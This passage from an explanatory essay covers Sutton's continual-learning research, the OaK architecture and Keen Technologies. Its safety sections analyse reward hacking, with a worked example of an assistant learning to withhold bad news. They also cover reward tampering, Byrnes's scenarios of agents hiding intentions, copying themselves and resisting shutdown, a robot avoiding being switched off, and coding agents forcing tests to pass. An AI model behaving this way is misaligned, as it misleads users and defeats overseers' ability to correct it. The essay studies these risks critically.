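The idea is that a weight's steps have been too small if it keeps moving in the same direction and too large if it keeps reversing. For the first weight, the step size is again 0.1, the error is 2 and the input is 1, and θ is set to 0.1. If h is 0.5, the weight has recently been rising and the new example pushes it up again, so β increases by 0.1, the step size grows to about 0.11, and the weight moves by 0.22 instead of 0.2. If h is −0.5, the new example reverses the recent trend, so the step size shrinks to about 0.09 and the weight moves by 0.18.

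*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) compared IDBD with RMSProp and Adam, two standard methods that also adjust the step size for each weight. In one test problem with 20 inputs, the correct weight was always zero for fifteen inputs and either +1 or −1 for the other five, and every 20 examples one of those five switched sign. This is a small version of the forgetting problem, since a good learner should leave fifteen weights alone and keep changing five. After 200,000 steps, IDBD did as well as a version given the best constant step sizes in advance. Adam and RMSProp did slightly worse than a single fixed step size for all the weights.

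The standard methods failed because they scale each step by the typical size of the error signal, which was the same for all 20 inputs, so they could not distinguish a stable weight from a changing one. In another test, a single target drifted at varying speeds. Faster drift produced larger errors, so RMSProp took smaller steps when larger ones would have helped.

These problems are tiny, however. IDBD also has a serious weakness in that its user still has to choose θ, and the best value depends heavily on the scale of the data. When Degris and colleagues changed the size of the target weights from 0.1 to 10, the best θ shifted by five orders of magnitude. They concluded that optimising step sizes in deep networks in a practical way was "still an open research question".

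Researchers have made some progress since. In *SwiftTD*, Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton (2024) combined learned step sizes with temporal-difference learning and added a limit on how fast the system can learn. They report more accurate predictions than existing algorithms. *MetaOptimize* (2024) adjusts step sizes during training for whole blocks of a network, such as layers. This is more practical for large networks, but it doesn't give every weight its own step size.

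Small step sizes can't solve the whole problem. A weight that hardly changes preserves old knowledge but can store little new knowledge, so a network that protected all its weights would stop learning. To keep learning, a network also needs a supply of fresh units.

### How networks lose the ability to learn

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024), a Nature paper with Sutton among its six authors, showed how badly standard networks run out of such units. The main experiment paired off 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images and then sorted 200 new ones. The tasks were equally hard on average, so any decline in the scores meant that the network was getting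 worse at learning.

The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no inner layers and can't build features. The researchers tried many network designs and settings, which affected when the decline began but rarely prevented it.

In a second experiment, a larger network learned five categories of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network that started from scratch each time, because its earlier learning helped. After 40 categories the advantage disappeared, and at 100 categories its accuracy was 5% lower than that of the network that started from scratch.

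The third experiment is the most relevant to Sutton's programme because it used reinforcement learning. A simulated robot ant learned to walk with PPO, a popular algorithm that developers also use to train language models from human feedback. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps, and after the first change the ant did worse and worse. When they kept the friction constant, the ant improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. An agent that changes its behaviour also changes the data it learns from, so it has to keep learning even in a stable environment.

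The researchers found that, along with the decline, the networks' weights grew larger, units became redundant, and many units died, giving the same output for every input and no longer able to learn. In one long series of digit-recognition tasks, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks. With Adam, one of the most widely used training methods, the figure was about 60%.

### Putting randomness back

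A new network starts with small random weights, which give it a variety of units to build on. Ordinary training uses up this variety and never replaces it. Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which is standard training that also occasionally resets a little-used unit to random weights.

The algorithm keeps a running score for each unit, based on the size of its output multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. A unit with a low score has little influence on the rest of the network. Occasionally, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The zeros keep the new unit from disturbing what the network already does. They also give it a score of zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to become useful. In the experiment with 100 categories, the algorithm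 replaced only about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

This eliminated the loss of plasticity in the image experiments and nearly all of it in the ant experiments. Sutton describes the method as "generate and test" because it creates new units at random and then tests their usefulness through ordinary training.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting deep learning requires a random component, but their results don't show that randomness is indispensable. L2 regularisation, an old, non-random method that pulls weights towards zero, let a network go on improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. But it only partly solved the problem in the digit tasks, and with constant friction it kept the ant's weights so small that the ant couldn't settle on a good way of walking. Continual backpropagation was the best method they tested, though for the ant they had to combine it with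 a little L2 regularisation because the results were otherwise very sensitive to the settings.

It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to the largest models. The researchers couldn't run the same study on language models, because a single training run costs millions of dollars and they needed thousands of times more computation than one run takes. In the digit tasks, bigger networks lost less plasticity, though even the biggest lost some. Kumar and colleagues complain that many artificial tests of continual learning change in unnatural ways, and a sudden switch from cats and houses to stop signs and buses seems to be such a change. But Dohare and colleagues also found loss of plasticity in a small test where the data changed gradually.

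Later researchers accept that loss of plasticity is a real problem but disagree about its cause. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites explanations based on dormant units, on the curvature of the error surface that training descends, and on a combination of curvature and noise. Without an agreed cause, researchers can't be sure that a cure for small networks will work in much larger ones.

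None of these experiments shows that continual backpropagation prevents forgetting. Dohare and colleagues distinguish forgetting from loss of plasticity, and in the experiment with 100 categories they kept training the network on the old categories so that forgetting wouldn't affect the results. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) addresses both problems together. Sutton's own cure also combines two methods, and he spoke of combining them "really well" as something still to be done. His remark that forgetting is "totally curable" is therefore a prediction, although he has working versions of both methods.

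Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers couldn't simply add the new algorithms to an existing language model. They would have to train a new model from scratch, because the step sizes have to develop along with the knowledge. That makes a full-scale test expensive, especially for a small laboratory.

### OaK's cycle

Continual deep learning would give an agent features that improve throughout its life. OaK is Sutton's proposal for turning those features into skills and plans. According to the blogger galtay's summary of Sutton's 2025 talk, Sutton wants the design to contain nothing specific to any one world, to grow from experience at runtime, and to be limited in sophistication only by computing power.

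The central concept is the option, a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping. In *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton describes five steps that the agent repeats throughout its life. Suppose a household robot receives reward when its owner is pleased, and the owner likes tea.

1. Feature. The robot's network develops a unit that is active when the kettle contains hot water. The unit turns out to be useful for predicting reward, so the robot ranks it highly.

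2. Subtask. The robot sets itself the problem of making that feature active. Ordinary reward still counts while it works on this, so flooding the kitchen would be a bad solution.

3. Option. By trial and error, the robot learns to fill the kettle, switch it on and wait, and to stop when the water is hot.

4. Model. The robot learns what the option leads to. After about four minutes there will be hot water, a little less charge in its battery and no spills.

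5. Planning. The robot uses this prediction to make decisions. If its owner usually comes home at six, it should start by 5:56.

In the last step, planning, the option and its model let the robot treat boiling the kettle as one jump. If the robot chooses an action ten times a second, this takes 2,400 actions, and a plan that considered each one separately would be far too long. The robot can then build further features, such as "a cup of tea is ready", and make those into subtasks too.

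Sutton and colleagues' tenth step already contains most of this cycle. In OaK, the agent also continually checks whether each feature, subtask, option and model is useful, so that it can remove those that aren't. If the owner installs a boiling-water tap, the kettle option will stop helping the robot plan, and the robot should eventually delete it and try something new. OaK also has an "option keyboard" that lets the agent combine options as a pianist combines notes in a chord. The robot could carry a tray level while walking to the sitting room, even if it had learned the two skills separately.

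Sutton gave another OaK talk at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, days after announcing Oak Lab. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (Hu, 2026, in Chinese) reports that he criticised the industry for treating world models as low-level physics simulators. He said a model should be able to answer questions such as whether taking a job would make someone happy, and that the agent alone should define subproblems.

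The agent doesn't choose its ultimate goal, however. OaK gives it a great deal of freedom in how it pursues reward, but the reward itself is defined from outside. The robot invents the kettle subtask itself, for example, but does so to earn that reward.

### What works and what is still a proposal

Sutton is open about the gaps. Hu reports that he said in July 2026 that OaK closes the loop in theory but that nobody can build it yet, and that AGI might take another five, ten or even twenty years. In the 2025 talk, according to galtay, Sutton graded OaK's parts from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". An intermediate grade covered parts that would be finished if continual deep learning worked, which again shows how much depends on step two.

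| Part of the programme | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Learned step sizes | IDBD for simple networks; SwiftTD for predicting reward | A practical method for every weight in a deep network |
| Fresh units | Continual backpropagation, tested on images and a simulated ant | Tests on the largest models, and proof that old knowledge survives |
| Useful features | Methods for generating and ranking candidates | A general way to find features worth making into subtasks |
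| Options and their models | An established theory and learning algorithms | Learning many at once from a single stream of experience |
| Planning | Effective methods where the rules are known, as in board games | Planning with approximate models and options that the agent found itself |
| OaK as a whole | An outline | A working system |

Learning options is difficult in practice because a robot may have hundreds of them but only one body, so it can't practise them all separately. It has to learn about boiling the kettle, for example, from whatever relevant experience it gets while doing other things. Reinforcement learning has methods for this, but Sutton and colleagues listed the advanced forms of these methods among the areas that needed improvement.

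Choosing features may be harder still. The robot can find out whether a feature deserves a subtask only by learning the option, learning its model and seeing whether the model improves its plans. This takes time and computing power, and there are far more possible features than the robot could try. OaK's ranking system is supposed to concentrate on the promising ones, and how well it does so will probably determine whether the cycle produces useful skills or a huge number of pointless ones.

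Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the field has no examples of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it. That is an overstatement, since DeepMind's MuZero learned models of chess, Go and Atari games and planned with them. Javed immediately qualified the claim, saying that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself. This narrower claim is much more plausible, and it describes more precisely what OaK would add.

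### What the Plan contains about safety

The Alberta Plan contains nothing about safety, alignment or human control of AI, and none of its twelve steps involves checking what an agent has learned. The word "control" appears often, but it refers to the agent's control over its input signals. "Value" is a technical term for a number such as an estimate of future reward.

The Alberta Plan discusses consequences only in its introduction, where Sutton and colleagues write that understanding intelligence will profoundly affect the economy, society and individual lives. They accept that these effects are hard to foresee and that every powerful technology has "the potential for abuse". But they are "convinced" that more far-sighted and complex intelligence "will overall be good for the world", though they give no argument for this.

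Technical papers often leave such questions out, and the Plan describes basic research with no planned product. It is more surprising that the Plan doesn't discuss who should choose the reward or what happens if they choose badly, because the reward is part of the design and defines the agent's ultimate goal. Dohare and colleagues mention in passing that developers fine-tune language models partly to meet safety goals and then freeze their weights. The Plan's agents would never stop learning, which raises separate questions about control.

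The Plan doesn't mention succession either, and it gives technical reasons for the choices that might seem to reflect Sutton's views on it. It puts little weight on human data and human assistance, on the grounds that such methods usually don't scale with computing power. The agent sets its own subtasks because no designer could know in advance which ones it will need. Linking these choices to a belief that AIs should eventually take over is a weak inference, since the technical reasons are enough to explain them. A researcher who feared succession could accept all of these reasons, but would probably want to add a step on how people choose the reward and correct the agent when it goes wrong.

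## Whether an agent that keeps learning can be kept safe

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that a language model's knowledge stays correct because people check it during training and then freeze it. The knowledge of an agent like OaK would never be frozen. Sutton said Oak Lab's biggest ambition is a mind that keeps changing and still stays coherent, "rather than drifting off into crazy land". He was talking about whether the agent's knowledge would stay accurate, not whether the agent would be safe. An agent with very accurate knowledge might still use it to earn reward in ways nobody wanted.

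Three features of OaK's design matter most for safety: reward drives the agent's behaviour, its weights keep changing after release, and it sets its own subtasks. These features would raise the same problems even if everyone working on OaK feared AI succession.

### What Silver and Sutton propose

Sutton has discussed some of these problems with his former student David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will soon learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. They object to the usual way of rewarding language models, in which an expert judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. A model trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as a rating of a cake recipe from someone who has eaten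 the cake.

A single measurement would make a poor guide to what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton sketch a reward with two levels. Suppose a user asks an assistant to improve her fitness. A neural network might compute the reward as:

reward = 0.7 × steps + 0.2 × sleep + 0.1 × heart-rate score

The assistant learns to raise this number. Meanwhile the user reports how satisfied she is, and her reports adjust the network. If she complains of exhaustion, the 0.7 might fall to 0.4 and the weight on sleep might rise. Silver and Sutton say this could "identify and correct any misalignment" with only a small amount of human data.

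Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that stop thinking in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they also see safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware fails or a pandemic changes society, and can notice when it is upsetting people. They argue that developers can also correct a bad reward by trial and error, so an agent told to make paperclips would get a new goal before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

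The last benefit they cite is that learning from the physical world takes time. A new drug still needs trials, however clever its designer, and this may put a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. That brake does slow work on drugs and robots, but it is weak for software and mathematics. In their own example, DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. Copying agents weakens the brake further, since Sutton told Patel that digital agents could share what they learn, and a thousand robots can collect a thousand days of experience in one day. Slow feedback also delays the people who check the agent, because a harm that takes a year to appear won't show up in a month of testing.

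### An assistant that learns to manage its ratings

The plan relies on users' reports, and an agent can influence those. Suppose an assistant pays a user's bills and reports to her every evening. She then rates the day out of 10, which gives the assistant its reward. For simplicity, there is one piece of bad news each day, such as a late fee. The assistant can tell her before she rates the day or wait until the next morning.

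The assistant starts by correctly estimating that telling her first earns a 7. It has never tried waiting, which it estimates would earn a 5. Like most reinforcement learning agents, it sometimes tries an action other than the one it rates highest, in this case one day in ten. When it waits, she gives a 9, because as far as she knows the day went well. With a step size of 0.1, each try moves the estimate for waiting a tenth of the remaining distance towards 9.

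| Day | Times it has waited | Estimated rating for waiting | What it usually does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | Tells her first |
| 30 | 3 | 6.1 | Tells her first |
| 60 | 6 | 6.9 | Tells her first |
| 70 | 7 | 7.1 | Waits |
| 100 | About 34 | 8.9 | Waits |

The assistant needs no concept of deception for this to happen. One habit simply earns higher numbers than the other.

Using the ratings to adjust the reward, as Silver and Sutton suggest, wouldn't remove the problem. The network would keep whatever mix of measurements went with high ratings, even one that encouraged the assistant to keep her evenings pleasant by withholding bad news. Asking for the rating a week later would help, since by then she would know about the fee. A grounded reward such as her bank balance would help too, because flattering her wouldn't raise it, but cancelling her home insurance would.

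*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) distinguishes this kind of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flawed measure, from reward tampering, in which it takes control of the measuring system. The assistant would be tampering if it logged into the rating app and entered a 10 itself. Tampering usually takes more skill and access, so hacking is the more immediate worry for small agents.

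Some developers already build agents along these lines. *Synergy* (2026) describes a general-purpose agent that infers its reward from what the user writes after it acts. The agent looks at several later messages, because the effects of an action may take time to appear, and makes smaller updates when it is less confident about the reward. These precautions would help if the user complained about the fee the next morning, but not if she never found out about it.

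### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that Silver and Sutton's plan would fail much more seriously than this. Byrnes works full-time on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably be this kind of agent, and says that no one, including him, has a good plan for making it safe.

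His argument starts with the fact that a reward function is computer code that calculates a number from measurements, so a developer can't just write "look after the user" in it. If the fitness assistant's reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the assistant could get more reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. A very powerful assistant could force the user to exercise and stop her from switching it off. Adding her satisfaction to the reward would give the assistant a reason to force her to say she was satisfied. His follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), predicts that such failures will come "roaring back" in future agents because their rewards are in code, not natural language.

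Byrnes considers the two-level reward separately, using an example in which the upper level can choose any mix of a hundred measurements. He calls this set of choices a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a clever way of choosing among the mixes would not help if every one of them would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously.

He also describes a failure, called goal misgeneralisation, that could occur even with a perfect reward function. Reward arrives only after the agent has acted, so when it plans, it has to rely on its value function's estimate. That estimate may match the reward in familiar situations but differ from it in new ones. For example, some people refuse to try an addictive drug because they judge it to be a bad idea, even though it would trigger their brain's reward system. Normally the reward corrects the estimate after the agent acts, but the correction may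 come too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its reward function.

Sutton unintentionally supported this part of the argument when he told Patel that nothing in gradient descent, the standard training method, makes a network generalise well to new situations, and that researchers fiddle with a network until it does. He was criticising language models, but an OaK agent's value function would also be a network that has to generalise. Better generalisation is one of his research goals, and achieving it might also help with safety.

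Byrnes then explains why developers might not notice the danger. At present they train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, and change something. He accepts that this works and will keep working for some time. But a sufficiently good planner would treat being switched off as an obstacle to plan around, and might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. Developers could infer very little about what would come next from impressive demonstrations and large profits up to that point.

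Byrnes argues that raising agents among people, as Javed and Sutton hope to do, may not make them safe, because an agent can learn what people value without coming to value it. Someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns that he wants ice cream and how to get some, but that doesn't make them want any. Byrnes thinks that most people pick up norms from each other because they have innate social drives, and that nobody yet knows how to write those drives into a reward function.

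His argument is convincing as a criticism of the proposal, because nothing in Silver and Sutton's sketch would make an agent care about people, but less convincing as a prediction. He says people could be all but certain that a powerful agent of this kind was only pretending to be nice. That requires the agent to be capable of a long deception and to gain from it, and many badly designed rewards would just produce agents that do their jobs badly. He also offers no experiment showing at what point agents would go from clumsy to dangerous, though he says an experiment might not reveal this in time.

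### Replies to Byrnes

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X. He responds to worries about AI more generally in a talk that Byrnes quotes, where he points out that the AIs people fear don't exist yet and asks whether people are projecting the threat onto them. Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton are happy to reason about algorithms to predict what future agents will be able to do, so they should be able to reason about the agents' motives in the same way. This seems right, particularly since people write the reward function as part of the design.

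In the podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver says he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe needs an enormous amount of research. He still hopes that an agent that understood human distress would change course as soon as its paperclip-making began to upset people. Byrnes objects that the agent could also reduce the signs of distress by controlling the people who show them.

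A commenter on Byrnes's post argues, more promisingly, that companies may have to solve reward hacking to build very capable agents at all. An agent that writes plausible papers with fake results is useless as a researcher, so its developers can't ignore the problem. Byrnes replies that they could give a person a reward button and tell her to press it only when she is sure the job is done, for instance when the money is in her account. He says this would produce a profitable agent until the agent became able to seize the button. The commenter is probably right that companies will fix the failures their customers notice, but that doesn't help with the bill-paying assistant, because its user is pleased with it.

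Rewarding an agent only for short-term results would give it less reason to make elaborate plans. Byrnes accepts that this might work, but points out that it would sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton present as a main advantage of their agents.

### Reward hacking in current systems

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives a small demonstration of how learning from reward can make a safe agent unsafe. The study tested agents built on two language models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, in five simple environments. In each round, an agent attempted a task several times and then wrote a reflection on those attempts to guide its next ones. In a boat-racing task, the models at first went round the course in the correct direction. Agents that reflected only on their reward abandoned this safe behaviour and used their reflections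 to exploit the reward.

The researchers then added a one-bit warning that told the agent whether something dangerous had happened. With it, the median number of safety violations fell to zero in all five environments for Claude Sonnet and in four of the five for Gemini 3 Flash. This is encouraging for Silver and Sutton, since very little feedback was enough to correct the agents. But the warnings came from a hidden score that measured what the researchers really wanted, and nobody has such a score outside a test environment.

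These agents learned by writing notes, and their weights stayed the same. Models whose weights change through reinforcement learning show similar behaviour. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* describes coding agents that learn to force tests to pass without writing code that works. It also warns that an agent trained in a simulation, where mistakes have no consequences, may carry an aggressive style of trial and error into settings where they do. Byrnes, writing in April 2025, saw small but increasing amounts of callous behaviour in language models as developers trained them with more reinforcement learning.

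Successful products show how closely behaviour follows the reward. Cursor's autocomplete model learns partly from whether programmers accept its suggestions. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) reports that this led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had far fewer to reject. The model had learned partly to make fewer suggestions, which is what most programmers would want. But a model rewarded only for its acceptance rate could go much further and offer only trivial suggestions, such as closing brackets.

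### Why a test on day one says less about day 100

An inspector who tested the bill-paying assistant on day 1 and again on day 60 would see it report bad news promptly both times, because its usual behaviour wouldn't have changed. Ten days after the second test, it would start holding bad news back. The only warning would be a rise in its estimate for waiting, from 5 to 6.9.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the general problem alignment drift, in which an agent's behaviour gradually moves away from what its developers intended and no single step looks abnormal. It cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but gives this figure only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. A busy assistant could have that many interactions in a week or two.

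A safety test of an agent that keeps learning can quickly go out of date. Suppose each day of learning has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault. An agent with no such faults on day 1 would have about a 37% chance of still having none after 100 days. If the daily chance were 0.1%, the figure would be about 90%. The value of the first test therefore depends heavily on the daily chance of a fault, which nobody knows for an agent that doesn't exist yet. Copies with different owners would each need their own tests.

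A frozen model avoids this problem, though its test results also become outdated as the world changes. Updating in batches is a compromise, since developers can test each new version before releasing it. But Cursor's cycle takes one and a half to two hours, so if it ran continuously, it would produce 84 to 112 new versions during a week-long outside evaluation.

Sutton's remedies for forgetting might help preserve safe habits, but they weren't designed to. Learned step sizes protect a weight when changing it would make the agent's predictions worse. If the agent habitually tells users bad news but gets less reward for it, the same method could help it unlearn the habit faster. Continual backpropagation might reset a unit that detects gas leaks, because the unit could be inactive for years. OaK's pruning could delete an emergency stop that the agent has never needed. Designers could exempt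 such parts from replacement if they knew which ones to protect.

Research on language models gives other reasons to expect safe behavior to be fragile. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests that self-improving agents drift away from safe behavior partly because their safety training comes late and is shallow. An agent that keeps refining how it pursues a goal may also come to neglect constraints on its methods. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that some training examples cause far more drift than others, so developers could filter out the worst ones. But measuring the drift takes a lot of computation, because researchers have to alter the model's weights in many directions and test its safety each time.

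*Beyond Static Models* (2026) argues that alignment can no longer be a one-off step for models that keep changing. Leaving out an optional term for memory, its proposed training objective is to minimise:

error on current preferences + λ × departure from earlier approved behaviour

The number λ sets how strongly the model's earlier learning limits new changes. If λ is zero, nothing protects the old safe habits, and if it is very large, the model can hardly learn anything new. A large λ would also preserve any mistakes in the behaviour that people approved earlier.

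### Subtasks that nobody chose

Boiling the kettle is a harmless subtask for OaK's household robot, but an agent could also pursue things that are useful for almost any goal, such as money, a charged battery or access to a locked room. Byrnes gives the example of a powerful agent with five years to teach someone Spanish. It could make copies of itself to earn or steal money, in case it needed to hire tutors or bribe the examiner. Nobody would need to give it that subtask, because the subtask follows from the goal and the long deadline.

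The robot could also learn to avoid being switched off. Suppose its owner often turns it off while it is making tea, and it misses the reward for the finished cup. The robot could learn that being near the owner's hand predicts a loss, and develop a subtask of keeping its distance. Designers could reduce this effect by giving the robot the reward it expected to earn, or by stopping its clock while it is off. Stopping the clock wouldn't be enough alone, because the robot would still miss the reward for the tea.

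Ordinary reward still counts during a subtask, which gives some protection, but only against harms the reward measures. If the robot's noise keeps a neighbour awake and the neighbour never complains to the owner, the robot has no reason to be quiet.

The design also has an advantage over language models, whose intermediate goals may be hard to find. An OaK agent would hold its subtasks in an explicit list, so people could read them, delete some and require approval for any that take more than, say, ten minutes.

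But the list would have no labels. The kettle subtask might appear as "make unit 4,817 active", and a person would have to watch the robot for some time to work out what that meant. Javed told Sequoia Capital that elite athletes develop very specific concepts for what they do and sometimes have no names for them. A robot with thousands of such concepts could produce subtasks faster than anyone could interpret them. Approval would be practical for the longest and most consequential subtasks, but probably not for all of them.

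### Correcting an agent in use

The best argument for the safety of continual learning is that the user can correct the agent's mistakes as it runs. Suppose she discovers on day 100 that the assistant has been holding back bad news, and starts rating it 2 each time it does. After four of these ratings, the rating it expects for waiting falls from 8.9 to below 7, and it goes back to telling her the bad news first. With a frozen assistant, she would have to wait for the developer to release a new version.

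Behdin and colleagues, who work at Amii, reject the idea that freezing a system makes it safer. They point out that a frozen system degrades as machines wear out, users change and new rules come in, until it fails or needs human help. Even an industrial robot arm that repeats one task loses accuracy as its joints wear. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* offers some support, since in one of its environments the agents that couldn't learn from feedback kept making the same mistake.

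They recommend testing a system continually while people use it, and keeping an older version ready to take over if the learner behaves unexpectedly. The ride-hailing company Lyft tested extensively in this way before releasing a system that keeps learning how to match drivers with passengers, alternating between the new and old systems and comparing the results. The new system brought in over $30 million of extra revenue a year, and passengers waited less. Lyft's team still said that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

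Behdin and colleagues limit their case to systems with a reward that "exists and can be trusted", an assumption Byrnes disputes. Their examples of reliable feedback include click-through rates and revenue, which measure a company's earnings more directly than its users' well-being. They also note that a recommendation system can change its users' tastes, so click-through rates might rise because the system has learned what people like or because it has led them to like what it offers.

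Correcting an agent while it is in use therefore works well for harms that people notice, can report and can tolerate a few times. It works badly for hidden harms, and not at all for irreversible ones. Restoring an older version of the software can fix an assistant that has become rude, but it can't recover money the assistant has already sent to a fraudster.

### From language models to OaK

Most of the evidence on drift comes from language models, and some of it probably doesn't apply to OaK. Studies of how safety training wears off apply only to models that have had such training. An OaK agent that learned only from experience would start without safety training or a language model's human habits. Byrnes considers those habits one reason to take a present-day model's friendliness at face value. By that reasoning, an OaK agent should worry people more than a language model of equal ability.

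The results on reward hacking should carry over better, because they depend on an agent learning to increase a number that doesn't quite match what people want. An early OaK agent might be slower to find loopholes, though, because it would have to discover each trick by trial and error, whereas a language model has already read about software tests and how to cheat on them.

That slowness is useful to researchers, and so is small size. They could give a simulated robot a reward with a known loophole, run it a thousand times from different starting points, and record when it finds the loophole and which weights change beforehand. They could then repeat the experiment with learned step sizes, protected units or a limit on subtasks. These experiments would not need a data centre, and they would fit the Alberta Plan's approach of starting with simple settings.

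Researchers would learn much more from such experiments about hacked ratings and lost habits than about the deception Byrnes fears. A simulated ant can't hide its intentions from the people who study it, so its good behaviour is no evidence of how an agent that could hide them would behave.

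## Keen Technologies under John Carmack

John Carmack founded Keen Technologies in 2022 after teaching himself machine learning, and the company has spent much of its time on small agents that learn in real time. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he recalls that Sam Altman tried to recruit him to OpenAI when Carmack knew only the basics of the field. Carmack instead asked OpenAI's chief scientist for a reading list and worked through about 40 papers. He then had to choose between working on AGI and working on cheap nuclear power. In *John Carmack*, an August 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he explained that a nuclear company would have needed politics and a decent-sized team. He thought AGI might take only tens of thousands of lines of code, which one person could write.

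That month he announced $20 million of funding. Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022) names the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman and the entrepreneur Daniel Gross as the lead investors. Patrick Collison of Stripe, Tobi Lütke of Shopify and the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Capital Factory also invested. Amii also lists the chip designer Jim Keller as an investor. Carmack could have paid the $20 million himself, but he said risking other people's money would make him more disciplined. He left Meta in December 2022 to work on Keen full time.

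Carmack told Dallas Innovates that he had "zero near-term business opportunities" and perhaps a couple of percent chance of success, but he thought the chance worth taking because success could be worth trillions of dollars. He wanted the investors' money to last about a decade, which works out at $2 million a year, enough to pay for a handful of researchers but not for training a frontier model. According to Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's New Holy Grail*, Keen began in Carmack's Dallas house, with the engineer Gloria Kennickell and his brother Peter as chief financial officer.

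Carmack gave a 60% chance that AGI would show "signs of life" by 2030, and 95% by 2050. By "signs of life" he meant a being running on computers that most people would recognise as intelligent and conscious, even if it had little economic effect yet. When Sutton joined in September 2023, Carmack said that Keen loosely aimed for a prototype with the general intelligence of a toddler or young child by about 2030. Sutton gave a more modest goal of algorithms that could feed into an intelligent program by then. Snyder (2023) reports both accounts of the goal in *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry 'groupthink'*.

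Carmack admitted to Snyder that nobody knew which problems they had to solve. Yet TechSpot's *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030* quotes him as saying "there is not that much left to do". He can hold both opinions because he thinks AGI needs fewer than six more insights, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope.

### What Sutton could decide

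According to Snyder, Sutton was to lead research at Keen into what intelligence is and how a machine can learn it. That role is bigger than the title "research scientist" suggests, and it probably gave him a large say in which questions the company studied. But he kept his Alberta posts, and Amii called the arrangement a partnership. There is no public account of him holding an executive position or controlling money or hiring. Carmack had founded the company, raised its money and chosen its direction before Sutton arrived.

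Keen's main publication also suggests that Sutton's influence had limits. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), whose five authors include Sutton and Carmack, describes a robot that learns to play video games. The robot learns in real time from its own experience, as Sutton recommends, but its software uses a version of Adam, the standard training method that did badly against IDBD in small tests, and repeatedly relearns from a store of old experiences. Sutton's new company wants agents that learn from each moment as it comes, without storing anything. The paper's purpose was to test existing algorithms, so it isn't evidence of a quarrel, but it wasn't a step towards OaK either.

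### Carmack on takeoff, ethics and regulation

Carmack told Fridman that he doesn't believe in a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from roughly human-level AI to something far more powerful, and that the idea of an AI abruptly taking over the world isn't credible. He expects machines that behave like animals first, then something like a toddler with severe learning difficulties. An "army of engineers" and teachers could then work on it. Unlike schoolteachers, they could restore an earlier version of the AI or try two curricula on identical copies.

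If Carmack is right that there won't be a fast takeoff, people would have time to notice problems and fix them. But his other predictions make a slow takeoff less likely. If AGI needs only a few simple insights and adequate computers already exist, progress could be abrupt once somebody finds the last insight. He also told Fridman that after the toddler stage AGI would be "a done deal". The product he has in mind is a remote worker that customers can copy on demand. Even if each copy improved slowly, a company could go from one worker to thousands as fast as it could rent the hardware. Carmack didn't define "fast", so he may only have been ruling out a takeoff within days or weeks.

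Carmack has shown little interest in the ethics of AI. eMarketer's *Startup Keen Technologies raises $20M to advance controversial AGI* quotes him, via Salon, as saying "I really stay away from any of those discussions". The article doesn't include the question he was answering, so the quotation is weak evidence of how he would run a laboratory with a dangerous system.

The nearest evidence of Carmack's views on regulation is his complaint to Fridman that "social optics" had held back nuclear power, a technology that could supply most of the world's energy. He also said he didn't much care about convincing people that AGI was real, because businesses would adopt it if it made money. Someone with these opinions would probably dislike heavy regulation of AI, but neither remark is a position on AI law.

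### Colleagues, not successors

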